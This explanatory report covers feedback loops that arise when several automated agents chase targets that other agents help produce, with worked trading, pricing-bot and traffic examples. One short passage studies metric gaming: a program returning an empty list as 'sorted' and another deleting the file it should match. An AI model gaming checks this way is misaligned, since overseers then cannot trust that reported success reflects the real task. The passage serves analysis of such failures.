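# Setting objectives for AI agents when other agents produce the measured quantity

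## What it means for other agents to produce a target

Companies often instruct an automated system to act on a number, such as by following trading volume, raising engagement, or keeping the return on advertising above some floor. This works reasonably well when the number comes from outside the system, but when other automated systems with similar instructions largely produce it, each system's actions change the others' target. The number can then rise, fluctuate, or settle at a bad level even if what it is supposed to measure has not changed.

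Suppose two programs each have a large block of shares to sell and an instruction to trade 10% of all volume. Everyone else in the market trades 8,000 shares a minute. Each program sells a tenth of the previous minute's total, and for simplicity, every share it sells adds to the total. In the first minute, neither program sells anything, so the total is 8,000. In the second, each sells 800 and the total is 9,600. In the third, each sells 960 and the total is 9,920. The total keeps rising until it levels off at 10,000, with each program selling 1,000 shares a minute.

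Trading by the rest of the market hasn't changed, so a tenth of it is still 800 shares. Whoever chose the 10% presumably wanted to sell no faster than the market could absorb. Each program now sells 25% more than those 800 shares because it counts its own trades and the other program's as market activity. The error here is modest and stops growing, but with ten such programs the same rule would add another 8,000 shares to the total every minute until one of them ran out of shares to sell. Real funds give instructions like this, and a program following one was running in the US market during the Flash Crash of 2010.

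Here, an *agent* is any automated system, from a fixed trading rule to a language model, that chooses actions to reach a set target. The *target* is the measured quantity that the agent has to raise, hold, match or follow. Volume in the example is a *jointly produced quantity* because its value depends on the outputs of several agents. The 8,000 shares are the *outside input*, the part of volume that would exist if no agent reacted to it. An objective is *reflexive* when its target moves in response to the agents pursuing it, and *non-reflexive* when the target doesn't respond to them or moves too little to matter. "Sell 60,000 shares by four o'clock" is non-reflexive because trading can't change the time. An instruction to trade 0.1% of volume is also non-reflexive for practical purposes, because two programs following it would raise the total by only about 0.2%.

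### Three ways the number can move

A's own sales raise the number A is following. B's reactions raise it too, since B sells more when A does. Another agent may also be selling for reasons unrelated to volume. Suppose a program C sells 500 shares a minute on a timer. The total now settles at 10,625 and A and B each sell about 1,060, but C goes on selling 500 whatever they do. A's output and B's reactions form a loop, because a change in either one changes the other, which in turn affects the first. C's sales add to the total that A and B respond to, but C is outside the loop because it doesn't respond to them.

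C's sales therefore belong to the outside input, even though a machine makes them. Whether the objective is reflexive depends on how much of the number comes from machines that respond to it, so the total proportion that comes from machines is a poor guide.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) draws a similar distinction for predictive models, between exogenous changes in data, which arise independently of a deployed model, and endogenous changes, which the model's deployment causes. An ageing population changes a hospital's patients whatever software the hospital runs, whereas a triage system may alter the pattern of arrivals. The distinction is harder to apply with several agents. A team responsible only for A might well treat B's trades as exogenous "market conditions", but the part of B's selling that responds to A is endogenous.

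### Four forms of target

A target can be a level, a share, a ratio or a rank, and each responds differently when every agent doubles its output. A level, such as total volume or total hours watched, doubles, so an agent whose job is to raise it appears to have succeeded. A share, which is one agent's output divided by the total, stays the same, although holding it now takes twice the output. The effect on a ratio depends on whether the agents produce its numerator or its denominator. For example, if every advertiser doubles its bids and shoppers buy no more than before, the price of an advertisement doubles and sales per advertising dollar fall by half. A rank stays the same, although every agent has done twice the work.

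Because A and B have share targets, neither looks wrong when inspected separately. Once the total has settled, each program's log shows 1,000 shares sold out of 10,000, as instructed. The excess appears only when someone compares the total with the outside input, which neither log records.

### Where the ideas come from

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton describes an imaginary solvent bank that fails because enough depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. Merton defined the pattern as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false belief come true. He contrasted it with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. A footnote covers the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the prediction fails. Merton's most useful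 warning for a reviewer is that the prophet will afterwards cite events as proof of having been right. Similarly, agents that have pushed a number up leave a record in which the rise looks justified. But Merton's pattern starts from a false belief, and A and B don't need one, because volume really was 9,600 when they read it.

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), John Maynard Keynes gave a version in which nobody has to be mistaken. He compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. Each competitor has to guess what the others will pick, knowing that they are guessing too. Similarly, it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment you believe is worth 30 if you also expect the market to value it at 20 in three months.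 Keynes called this behaviour an inevitable result of how the market is organised. He added that it makes a vast difference whether investors who buy on long-term prospects, which are an outside input, outweigh those who are reacting to each other.

This report takes the word *reflexive* from the investor George Soros's *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle* (2014). In Soros's account, market participants try both to understand a situation and to change it to their advantage. When they do both at once, the facts stop being an independent check on their views, because their views have helped to produce the facts. Negative feedback brings views and reality closer together, and positive feedback drives them apart. Views can also change the thing being measured. For example, a company whose shares are overpriced can issue more of them and raise its earnings per share,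 at least for a while. Soros limits reflexivity to situations with "thinking participants" and leaves largely open whether a computerised stock-trading program counts as one. This report uses the word more broadly, so that it also covers the loop between A and B, which each compute one line of arithmetic and have no views.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down when someone tries to use it for control. In the early 1970s central banks began adopting monetary targets, and each tended to pick the measure of money with the steadiest past relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend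 to collapse" under pressure for control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation; it appears in print in Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). Marilyn Strathern's 1997 restatement is now better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Most later work on the law considers one optimiser and one metric. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sorted the ways in which pushing a metric too far becomes useless or harmful. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, then asked what changes when several agents are pushing, and listed five types of failure:

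- accidental steering, where agents together move a system in a way that at least one of them did not anticipate
- coordination failure, where agents with compatible goals get in each other's way
- adversarial optimisation, where an opponent exploits gaps in a victim's model
- input spoofing and filtering, where an opponent fakes or hides the evidence a victim learns from
- goal co-option, where an opponent takes control of the system the victim runs on

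Accidental steering and coordination failure, unlike the last three, need no opponent, and they are the closest to the subject here. In one of Manheim's toy models, each agent raises its own variable and cannot see the others'. The shared goal improves with the sum of the variables up to a threshold, past which the whole sum counts as a loss. If the threshold is 100 and each agent contributes 9, eleven agents produce a benefit of 99, but a twelfth takes the sum to 108 and turns the benefit into a loss of 108. Each agent's own metric stays at 9. Manheim also cites a real case with only two agents, in which simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until an ordinary biology book was priced at tens of millions of dollars.

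Machine learning researchers came to the problem by studying prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that judges an applicant likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source, but in this setting the data depend on which model is deployed, and that model is then evaluated on them.

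Perdomo and colleagues' simplest example is a biased coin. A forecaster publishes an estimate of how far the coin leans away from even odds, and the true lean is a fixed amount plus a fraction of the published figure. If the fixed amount and the fraction are both 0.2 (illustrative values), publishing 0.2 makes the true lean 0.24. Refitting the forecast to 0.24 makes the true lean 0.248, and with repeated refitting the forecast and the true lean converge to 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.25. The same calculation gave the increase from 8,000 shares to 10,000 for A and B. They call a forecast such as 0.25 *performatively stable* because refitting it to the data it causes gives the same forecast.

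With the same values, the *performatively optimal* forecast, which has the lowest average squared error on the data it causes, is about 0.33. Publishing it makes the coin lean only 0.27, so the forecast overstates the lean. It still scores slightly better than the stable forecast (an error of 0.183 against 0.188), because publishing a larger figure makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to guess. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls this *steering*, in which a model does well by changing the world to make it easier to predict, as opposed to *learning*, in which it fits the world as it is. Pressure to score well is enough to produce steering.

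Early theory mostly assumed that predictions only weakly influence outcomes, an assumption that *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls "patently false in practice". It also dealt with a single forecaster. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extended it to several, with the example of competing mapping apps. Each app forecasts travel times and drivers choose routes accordingly, so the traffic that every app then measures depends on all the forecasts. Forecasters in the same market don't always affect each other's outcomes in this way. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes banks that compete for one pool of customers, banks that have their own customers who also watch what other banks do, and banks whose customers are isolated from one another.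 A bank in the last group may still influence its own borrowers, but other banks' models don't affect its default rate.

### How this differs from gaming a metric

The usual worry about targets is that an agent will follow its instruction literally and defeat the purpose. Manheim repeats well-known examples in which one program returned an empty list, which counts as sorted, and another deleted the file containing the output it was supposed to match. In such cases, the fault can be found by examining what the agent did. Examining A or B would reveal no such fault, because each follows its instruction honestly and on accurate data, yet the number still goes wrong. Manheim's definition of a multi-agent failure accordingly does not require malicious behaviour by any agent, though it allows for it.

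A practical way to tell the two apart is to run the agent alone. A program that returns empty lists will still return them. When A runs alone, it sells 889 shares a minute instead of 800, and this remaining error disappears if A leaves its own sales out of the count. When both programs run with that correction, each still sells 889, because neither can distinguish the other's sales from an ordinary investor's. The problem can therefore persist even if A's owner writes a program with no errors.

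The distinction between accidental loops and deliberate exploitation is not perfectly clear, because anyone who notices an accidental loop can exploit it. Manheim describes traders who buy or sell to trigger other programs and then profit from the price change. But the loop has to exist before anyone can exploit it, and policing misconduct would not remove it.

### The order of work

Anyone setting or reviewing an objective like this should first trace who produces the number and which of them react to it. That gives the figures needed to calculate whether the reactions die out or build on each other. The reviewer should then check how that kind of target fails, because volume, advertising returns and rankings go wrong in different ways. If an objective that other agents cannot move would serve the same purpose, replacing the target is better than guarding it. If the target has to stay, there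 should be limits on how far and how fast an agent may follow it. Finally, the agent should be tested with the others running, because a trial of A by itself would have shown 889 shares a minute, and probably nobody would have asked about B.

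## Tracing who produces the measured number

The reviewer first lists everything that adds to the number, including the output of the agent under review. For each entry, the reviewer asks who produces it and whether it would change if the number changed. The reviewer then labels the entry as outside input, the agent's own output, or the output of other agents that react to the number.

Here is the list for the two volume-following programs from the previous section when C, the program that sells on a timer, is also running. The reviewer is responsible for A.

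| Source | Shares a minute | Reacts to total volume? | Label | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the market | 8,000 | No | Outside input | 75% |
| C | 500 | No | Outside input | 5% |
| A | 1,062.5 | Yes | Own output | 10% |
| B | 1,062.5 | Yes | Other agents' output | 10% |

The three programs produce about 25% of the volume, but programs that react to the volume produce only 20% of it. On the web, the gap between the automated share and the reacting share is probably much wider.

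Real lists are incomplete. A's owner can fill in A's row exactly from A's log, but sees B's trades only as anonymous volume. It is best to give unidentified output its own row and calculate the shares twice, once as if none of it reacts and once as if all of it does. With only A's log, the reacting share could be anywhere from 10% to 100%, which is too wide to be useful. To narrow the range, the reviewer needs either labels that identify who produced each event or a statistical estimate based on the events' timing.

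### Identifying the source directly

In trading, this method works best for exchanges and regulators. An exchange knows which account sent each order, and a regulator can demand the records. An account label may still be too coarse, since one account can run both a program that follows volume and one that trades on a timer. The European Union's MiFID II rules therefore require trading venues to be able to identify which orders came from algorithms and which algorithm sent each one. Account records can also expose owners who trade with themselves to manufacture volume. Everyone else usually sees only the price, size and time of each trade, so a fund can label only its own orders and a broker only its clients'.

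A website's server logs the network address behind each request and the name that the visiting software sends. Many search engines' crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) send their real names, but other bots pose as ordinary browsers, so somebody has to infer which visitors are automated. Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects web traffic, runs one of the largest efforts to do this. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than 20% of the web sits behind its network.

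Cloudflare gives each request a score. According to its *bot score* documentation, one part of the system compares requests with a database of known malicious fingerprints and gives a score of 1 to those it confidently identifies as automated. A machine-learning model handles more sophisticated bots. In its public statistics, Cloudflare counts requests scoring 1 to 29 as automated and those scoring 30 to 99 as human, according to its *Bot classes* page.

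In June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that automated systems were making 57.5% of requests for web content, as reported in Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026). The live figure varies, and TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (2026) reported it as about 56%, with a high of 62% in the preceding week. At the end of September, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reported that more than half of the traffic reaching sites on its network was automated.

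The security company Thales reached a similar figure from its own observations. Its *Bad Bot Report* (2026) attributes 53% of web traffic in 2025 to bots, up from 51% in 2024. It classes 40% of all traffic as bad bots, such as programs that try stolen passwords, and 13% as harmless automation, such as search crawlers. Both companies sell services for managing bots, so they have some interest in the problem looking large.

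### What the web figures count, and what they miss

The automated share depends heavily on what is counted. Prince's 57.5% covers requests for HTML, the file that contains a page's text and structure. After fetching it, a person's browser normally fetches images, scripts and style sheets too, while many bots do not, so counting every request raises the human share. flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* points out that Cloudflare's own dashboard still showed about two-thirds of all traffic as human. The post is a polemic, but it is right that the unit of measurement determines whether bots or people are in the majority. A year earlier, FlowingData's *bots account for almost a third of web traffic* (2025) quoted Cloudflare's figure of around 30% for all web traffic.

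The June announcement also described the crossover as new, which is doubtful. Cloudflare (2025) found that people made about 43% of HTML requests at the start of 2025 and 47% on 2 December. Unless Cloudflare has since changed how it classifies requests, bots already made most HTML requests in January 2025, by almost the same margin as in June 2026.

The bot share also depends on the unit at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Tech Times reported that bots accounted for about 35% of its page views but roughly 65% of the traffic that cost it most to serve. The share also varies by location, and TechSpot reported that it was above 90% for requests from Gibraltar. A reviewer should therefore measure the share in the logs of the site concerned, in the same unit as the target, rather than apply the global share of requests to a target for page views.

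Any cut-off for detection will also misclassify some people as bots and some bots as people, and Prince called the classification "a bit messy". Thales reports that 24% of bot attacks used the Chrome browser to appear legitimate. Its figures on AI traffic cover only programs that identify themselves or that its systems can detect. It believes a much larger part goes unverified but doesn't estimate how much. Companies can also disagree about whether a program hid its identity. In 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of switching names and network routes to reach sites that had blocked it, and Perplexity rejected the analysis.

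One person's request can also turn into many automated ones. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, the engineer Sandi Besen estimates that a single question to a research agent sets off about 20 searches. These searches are outside input as long as the agent isn't reacting to the site's visitor count. But if each search leads to a visit, the site records about 20 visits where it used to record one, although the person is no more interested than before. Even with correct labels, anyone who used the count to measure human interest would overestimate it.

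For setting an objective, though, the biggest limitation of these figures is that they don't separate visitors that react to a site's numbers from those that don't. Cloudflare found that in 2025, search crawlers made up 40% of the traffic from bots whose identity it had verified, and AI crawlers made up 20%. A crawler that visits on a fixed schedule is like C. Google's AdsBot, which checks pages where Google's advertisements appear, also adds visits to a page regardless of how many the page gets. A shopping assistant that chooses products by their popularity is more like B, as is a program that somebody runs to inflate a competitor's or a client's engagement whenever it falls behind.

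A visitor's purpose is often unclear even when its identity is known. Weiss and colleagues report that crawlers serving several purposes, such as search and AI training, generate over 36% of crawler activity. Traffic from AI agents acting for users is growing fast, but *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), which summarises data from the company HUMAN Security, describes it as a tiny percentage of the total in 2025. The share of traffic that reacts to a site's own numbers is thus probably far below 57.5% for most sites. A site owner can estimate this share more closely by checking which visitors come more often after those numbers rise.

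### Estimating the share from timing

A fund that sees only anonymous trades can't fill in the list row by row, but it can estimate how many events were triggered by earlier ones, because triggered events tend to arrive in clusters. The usual tool for this is the *Hawkes process*, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971.

It is easiest to begin with events that don't affect each other. Suppose a price changes at random, on average 0.3 times a second, and no change makes another more likely. Statisticians call this a Poisson process, and 0.3 is its rate. In a Hawkes process, each event also raises the rate for a while. For example, each price change might immediately add 0.07 a second to the rate, with the addition then fading exponentially over a time constant of 10 seconds. A second change during that time adds another 0.07 on top of what remains. The rate at time *t* is

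λ(t) = μ + Σ h(t − tᵢ)

where μ is the background rate (0.3 here), the sum runs over all earlier events at times tᵢ, and *h* is the addition that remains from each one. The background rate represents events that come from outside, such as reactions to news.

The *branching ratio*, *n*, is the average number of further events that one event directly sets off. It equals the total area under *h*, which here is 0.07 × 10 = 0.7.

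Now follow a single outside event. It directly sets off *n* events on average. Each of those sets off *n* more, which makes n² in the next generation, then n³, and so on. Including the original event, the total is

S = 1 + n + n² + n³ + …

Multiplying S by *n* gives the same series without its first term, so nS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1 − n). This holds only if *n* is below 1. With n = 0.7, one outside event leads to 1/0.3, or about 3.3 events in all.

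Of those 3.3 events, one came from outside and the other 2.3 were triggered. In general, the number of triggered events is S − 1 = n/(1 − n). Dividing this by the total, 1/(1 − n), gives *n*, so the branching ratio is also the share of all events that other events trigger, and 1 − n is the share that comes from outside. The long-run rates agree, since 0.3 outside events a second lead to 0.3 × 3.33 = 1 event a second in total, 70% of them triggered.

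The volume example uses the same formula, with A and B's combined 20% replacing *n*. When the measured number is a quantity rather than a count of events, this 0.2 is the loop gain, which the next section calculates.

At n = 1 the formula no longer applies. Each chain of events still ends eventually, but the average length is infinite. When n is above 1, a single event can start a chain that never ends.

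An analyst can estimate *n* from real data without knowing who traded. The analyst chooses a general shape for *h*, then uses a computer to find the background rate, branching ratio and speed of fading that make the observed event times most probable.

### How much of the market's movement is its own

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, applied the method to nearly 300 million transactions in E-mini S&P 500 futures, heavily traded contracts on the main US share index, from January 1998 to August 2010. They counted changes in the mid-price, halfway between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell, rather than trades. The price of the last trade jumps between those two offers even when neither moves, which would have added false events. They counted about 24 million mid-price changes during regular trading hours.

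They estimated *n* separately in windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes, moving each window forward five minutes at a time. They kept the windows short because the model assumed a constant background rate, which is plausible only over a short period, but a window that is too short contains few events and cuts off longer chains of reactions. A statistical test of the model's fit rejected it in only 0.12% of the 10-minute windows and 12.6% of the 30-minute ones, but in more than half of the hour-long windows they also tried.

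The branching ratio was about 0.3 until mid-2000. It reached 0.6 by late 2002 and 0.7 by the end of 2006, then stayed mostly between 0.7 and 0.8. The outside share of price changes therefore fell from about 70% to under 30%. One outside price change led to about 1.4 changes in total, counting itself, at the beginning of the period and between 3.3 and 5 at the end.

Trading had also become much busier, so Filimonov and Sornette checked whether *n* was just measuring activity. They kept the number of price changes in each day but randomized their times, and the estimates fell far below those from the real data. The number of events alone therefore can't explain the real estimates, but changes in the background rate during the day still could, because randomizing the times removed those too.

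They attribute the rise mainly to algorithmic and high-frequency trading, but the timing fits only loosely. They put high-frequency trading at less than 10% of US equity orders in the early 2000s, yet *n* doubled between mid-2000 and late 2002. High-frequency trading grew by about 164% between 2005 and 2009, while *n* rose only slightly. Slower algorithms may account for some of the earlier rise. The model can't show whether they did, because a person who sells after seeing the price drop triggers an event just as a program does.

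The most interesting result for monitoring is a comparison of two sharp market falls in spring 2010. On 27 April, the market dropped after a rating agency downgraded Greece's debt, and *n* stayed within its normal range. On 6 May, the day of the Flash Crash, the price drop and volume were similar, but *n* rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95. It was already above its usual range at 14:30, about 15 minutes before the peak, when the trading rate was still similar to that of 27 April. Two days are too few to establish a warning signal, and Filimonov and Sornette chose them knowing what had happened.

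### The dispute over the estimate

In 2013 Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud used the same type of model on the same kind of futures and concluded that the market had been at or close to n = 1 all along. If so, there was no long rise in n, and almost every price change was a reaction to earlier ones.

The main difference was how long an event could keep having effects. Filimonov and Sornette let the influence fade exponentially, within short windows. Hardiman and colleagues let it fade much more slowly, so an event could trigger others long afterwards. With a longer memory, more events are attributed to earlier events and fewer to the background. Filimonov and Sornette had warned in 2012 that their short windows probably made *n* too low, since a price change before the window opens can trigger one inside it, and the model counts the second change as coming from outside.

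Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, replied that several faults could push the estimated branching ratio towards 1. The most important is a change in conditions. They simulated Poisson processes, in which no event triggers another, and switched the rate between levels. The fitted model returned a branching ratio near 1, although the true value was 0. A model with slowly fading memory is also sensitive to outliers. In the futures data, the longest gap between price changes was more than ten times the 99th-percentile gap, compared with about three times in simulated Hawkes data.

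A shortcut that Hardiman and Bouchaud published in 2014 illustrates the problem. It estimates *n*, the fraction of events triggered by other events, using only counts of events in long windows of equal length. In a Hawkes process, the variance of those counts divided by their mean approaches 1/(1 − n)². If events never trigger each other but arrive at random, averaging one per second in half of the windows and three per second in the other half, then 100-second windows have a mean count of 200 and a variance of 10,200. The ratio is 51, so the formula gives *n* = 0.86, even though the true value is 0 because every event came from outside.

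The reply shows that a reading near 1 can be false, but not that Hardiman and colleagues' reading was. The same bias might also explain part of the jump to 0.95 in the 2012 results, because conditions changed abruptly on 6 May 2010, although the calm reading on 27 April counts somewhat against that. In 2019, Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette used a model whose background rate could vary over time, and rejected n = 1 for the markets they examined. Sornette also co-wrote the earlier two papers, so this is not an independent verdict. But letting the background rate vary seems the better default for anyone starting now, because it directly addresses the most serious objection.

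### What a practitioner can do with it

The estimated level of *n* is much less reliable than its decimals suggest, and the multiplier is even less reliable. At n = 0.7, one outside event produces 3.3 events, while at 0.95 it produces 20 and at 0.99 it produces 100. Near 1, a difference of a few hundredths in *n* can therefore greatly change the estimate of how strongly the market amplifies news. It is better to report a range from several window lengths and several assumptions about memory. If the range includes values close to 1, the data do not determine the multiplier.

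Before using the estimate, an analyst should run the same code on artificial events that contain no triggering but follow the real daily pattern, including the busy opening and close and any scheduled announcements. If the code returns 0.5 on those events, 0.6 on the real data is weak evidence of triggering. After this test, changes in the estimate are more informative than its level, provided the method stays fixed and the analyst checks whether a sudden rise coincides with news.

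The choice of data can also bias the result. Filimonov and Sornette note that researchers who applied the same type of model to book sales and YouTube views selected blockbusters, which are close to *n* = 1 almost by definition. Someone who sets an engagement target should therefore estimate *n* on ordinary posts as well as those that spread widely.

Even a good estimate describes the whole market and doesn't separate machines from people or one agent from another. A small fund might find that 70% of price changes are reactions, while its own orders are a negligible part of the volume. Its program is then following a number that other traders largely produce and that it hardly moves on its own. That is reassuring only if few other funds run similar programs. The fund can't tell from its own log whether they do, but its broker may know.

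## Calculating whether the loop settles, swings or grows

Once a reviewer knows which agents react to the number, they can predict where it will go by calculating the *loop gain*. This is how much the number changes in the next round, through the agents' reactions, for each unit it changes in this one. A round is the time agents take to read the number and respond, which is a minute for A and B. If an outside investor sells 100 extra shares in one minute, A and B each sell 10 more in the next, so the gain is 20 ÷ 100 = 0.2. The minute after that they sell 4 extra shares between them, then 0.8, and the extra selling dies out. With a gain of 1.2, the 100 extra shares would instead lead to 120 more, then 144, and so on.

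### Volume-following algorithms

If several *volume-following algorithms* like A and B together trade a share P of recent volume, and the rest of the market trades X shares a minute, the loop gain is P. The formula for the branching ratio applies with P in place of *n*, so volume settles at X/(1 − P) shares a minute.

- With one program at 9%, volume settles at X/0.91, or 1.10X.
- With three programs at 30%, P is 0.9 and volume settles at 10X.
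- With four programs at 30%, P is 1.2 and the formula gives −5X, which is impossible for a volume. There is no resting point. Volume goes from X to 2.2X, 3.64X and 5.37X, and passes 30X after ten minutes.

The owners of the first three programs could not explain from their own settings what changed when the fourth arrived. Even with three programs, each sells 3X shares a minute, far more than the 0.3X that would be 30% of outside trading. This excess builds slowly, because the gap between volume and its resting point shrinks by only a tenth each minute. Volume reaches just 4.7X after five minutes and takes 22 minutes to close 90% of the gap, so a short trial would understate the problem.

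These figures assume that every contract sold adds exactly one contract to the total. The true number may be lower, if the program's sale replaces one that somebody else would have made, or higher, if the buyer quickly resells to another trader, who resells again. If each contract sold leads to k contracts of total trading, counting the sale itself, the gain is P × k. For a 9% rule, which the program running on 6 May 2010 followed, the gain is 0.09k. With k = 5, the gain is 0.45 and volume settles at 1.8X. The gain passes 1 only when k exceeds about 11, so a single 9% program needs a lot of reselling by others before volume can grow without limit.

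### Reactions that multiply

The gains of A and B add up because both programs react to the same total. When two agents react to each other in turn, their gains multiply. This happened with the Amazon pricing bots that Manheim cites, which the biologist Michael Eisen tracked daily in April 2011 and described in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Eisen's lab wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology book. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91.

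Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268, a rise of about 27% a day. Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. At 27% a day, rising from $134.97 to the peak would take about 51 days, so the bots had probably been running unattended for weeks.

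Each rule makes some commercial sense. profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen's preferred explanation is that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered, so it needed a margin. But any markup above 0.17% would have made the product of the two multipliers exceed 1. Neither rule used an outside input, such as what a buyer would pay or what the used copies cost, so the loop could settle only at a price of zero.

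### Loops that swing

In other loops, a rise leads to a fall. Fybish and Susnjak call these self-negating, and give the example of hospital software that flags patients likely to be readmitted. Staff then follow up with those patients, and fewer return. Such a loop has a negative gain, which usually helps hold a number steady, but it can overcorrect when agents act on old readings.

Suppose three mapping apps each route drivers using the number of cars that crossed a bridge in the last quarter-hour. For every 100 extra cars, each app sends 40 fewer across in the next quarter-hour. The bridge normally carries 1,000 cars, and an accident elsewhere raises this to 1,100. With one app, the gain is −0.4, and the count goes to 960, 1,016 and 994 as it settles. With all three, the gain is −1.2, and the count goes to 880, 1,144, 827 and 1,207. The swings grow because the apps together respond to every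 100 extra cars by sending 120 fewer, a quarter-hour late, and they keep growing until the apps run out of drivers to divert.

The table follows a disturbance of +100 under different gains.

| Loop gain | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +90 | +81 | +73 | Settles slowly |
| 1.2 | +120 | +144 | +173 | Grows |
| −0.8 | −80 | +64 | −51 | Swings, then settles |
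| −1.2 | −120 | +144 | −173 | Swings wider each round |

Comparing the gain with 1 in this way works when agents produce the number afresh each round, as with volume or traffic. Stock levels and account balances carry over from round to round, so the effect of delay has to be calculated separately. Suppose a program keeps a warehouse at 100 units by ordering the whole shortfall or returning the whole surplus. With prompt delivery, a stock of 80 goes straight to 100. If each order takes one extra round to arrive, the program orders 20 units, still counts 80, and orders 20 more. The stock then runs 80, 80, 100, 120, 120, 100, 80 and keeps repeating this cycle. If the program orders only half the shortfall, the stock settles after a few small swings. But if two programs each order half the shortfall and neither counts the other's orders, the stock cycles endlessly again.

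### Many agents with different reactions

With many agents, a single gain is hard to write down, because each agent may react strongly to some of the others and not at all to the rest. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) uses a *reflexivity matrix*, a table of how strongly each agent's action shifts each agent's best action. Each row represents an agent that reacts, and each column represents an agent it reacts to.

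Each entry comes from the curve of agent i's loss against its possible actions, which is shaped like a bowl with i's best action at the lowest point. When agent j changes its action, the data change and the bowl tilts, which moves the lowest point. Let *a* be the most that the curve's slope can change when j's action changes by one unit. Let μ be the curvature, the least that the slope rises for each unit of distance from the lowest point. The entry is *a*/μ, so a steeper bowl makes i less reactive to j. For example, if j can change the slope by at most 2 and the slope rises by at least 4 per unit, i's best action moves by at most 0.5 for each unit that j's action changes.

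All four entries in A and B's matrix of mutual influences are 0.1, because each program sells 0.1 more shares in the next round for every extra share that either sells in this one. The *spectral radius* is the factor by which such a matrix multiplies a disturbance each round in the long run. Here it is 0.2, the same as the loop gain.

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if the spectral radius is below 1, the agents converge on a single resting point from any start. The proof rests on several assumptions:

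- Every agent's loss curve has one lowest point and curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount.
- A change in the agents' actions alters the slope of each curve at most in proportion to its size, so nothing jumps at a cut-off.
- Agents can choose any number as their action, which excludes caps and floors.
- In each round, all the agents move at once to exactly the best action for the current data.
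- The matrix stays the same from round to round.

The argument compares two runs of the same system from different starting points, using a list of how far apart each agent's actions are in the two runs. After one round, the new list is no larger, entry by entry, than the matrix times the old one. After *t* rounds, it is no larger than the *t*-th power of the matrix times the original list. If the spectral radius is below 1, the powers of the matrix shrink to zero, so the two runs converge.

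The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result on matrices without negative entries, gives each agent a unit of measurement such that the largest gap between the runs, measured in these units, shrinks by a fixed factor every round. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that there is exactly one set of actions that the agents would leave unchanged, and that repeated rounds lead to it.

Two agents that affect only each other can settle even if one of them overreacts. Suppose agent 1 moves by 0.5 for each unit that agent 2 moves, and agent 2 moves by 1.5 for each unit that agent 1 moves. If agent 1 is off by 1, agent 2 is off by 1.5 in the next round, agent 1 by 0.75 in the one after, and then agent 2 by 1.125. The error is multiplied by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 every two rounds, so the factor per round, which is the spectral radius, is √0.75, or 0.87, and the pair settles. If agent 1's reaction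 rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the product is 1.2 and the spectral radius is 1.10, so the guarantee of settling no longer applies.

Real agents refit imperfectly. Mahrous and Di Pietro show that if each refit misses the best action by a bounded amount, the final error is at most that amount divided by one minus the shrinking factor. With a factor of 0.87, the limit is about 7.5 times that amount, and with 0.99 it is 100 times. A system with a factor just below 1 is therefore stable in theory but may be very inaccurate.

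Errors can grow in the first few rounds even when the spectral radius is below 1, because the spectral radius describes only long-run behavior. Suppose each unit of error in agent 2 adds 5 units to agent 1's error in the next round, agent 1 has no effect on agent 2, and each agent carries over half of its own last error. The spectral radius is 0.5, but an initial error of 1 in agent 2 alone gives agent 1 an error of 5 in each of the next two rounds before it starts to fall. Mahrous and Di Pietro found the same temporary growth in a simulation of 100 agents. An agent with a spending limit could reach that limit during those early rounds.

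### A simpler test, and what it misses

Narang and colleagues had earlier given a test based on one figure for each agent, which measures how strongly that agent's best action responds to everyone's actions combined. The test squares these figures, adds them up and takes the square root. If the result is below 1, there is a single stable point, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most that result.

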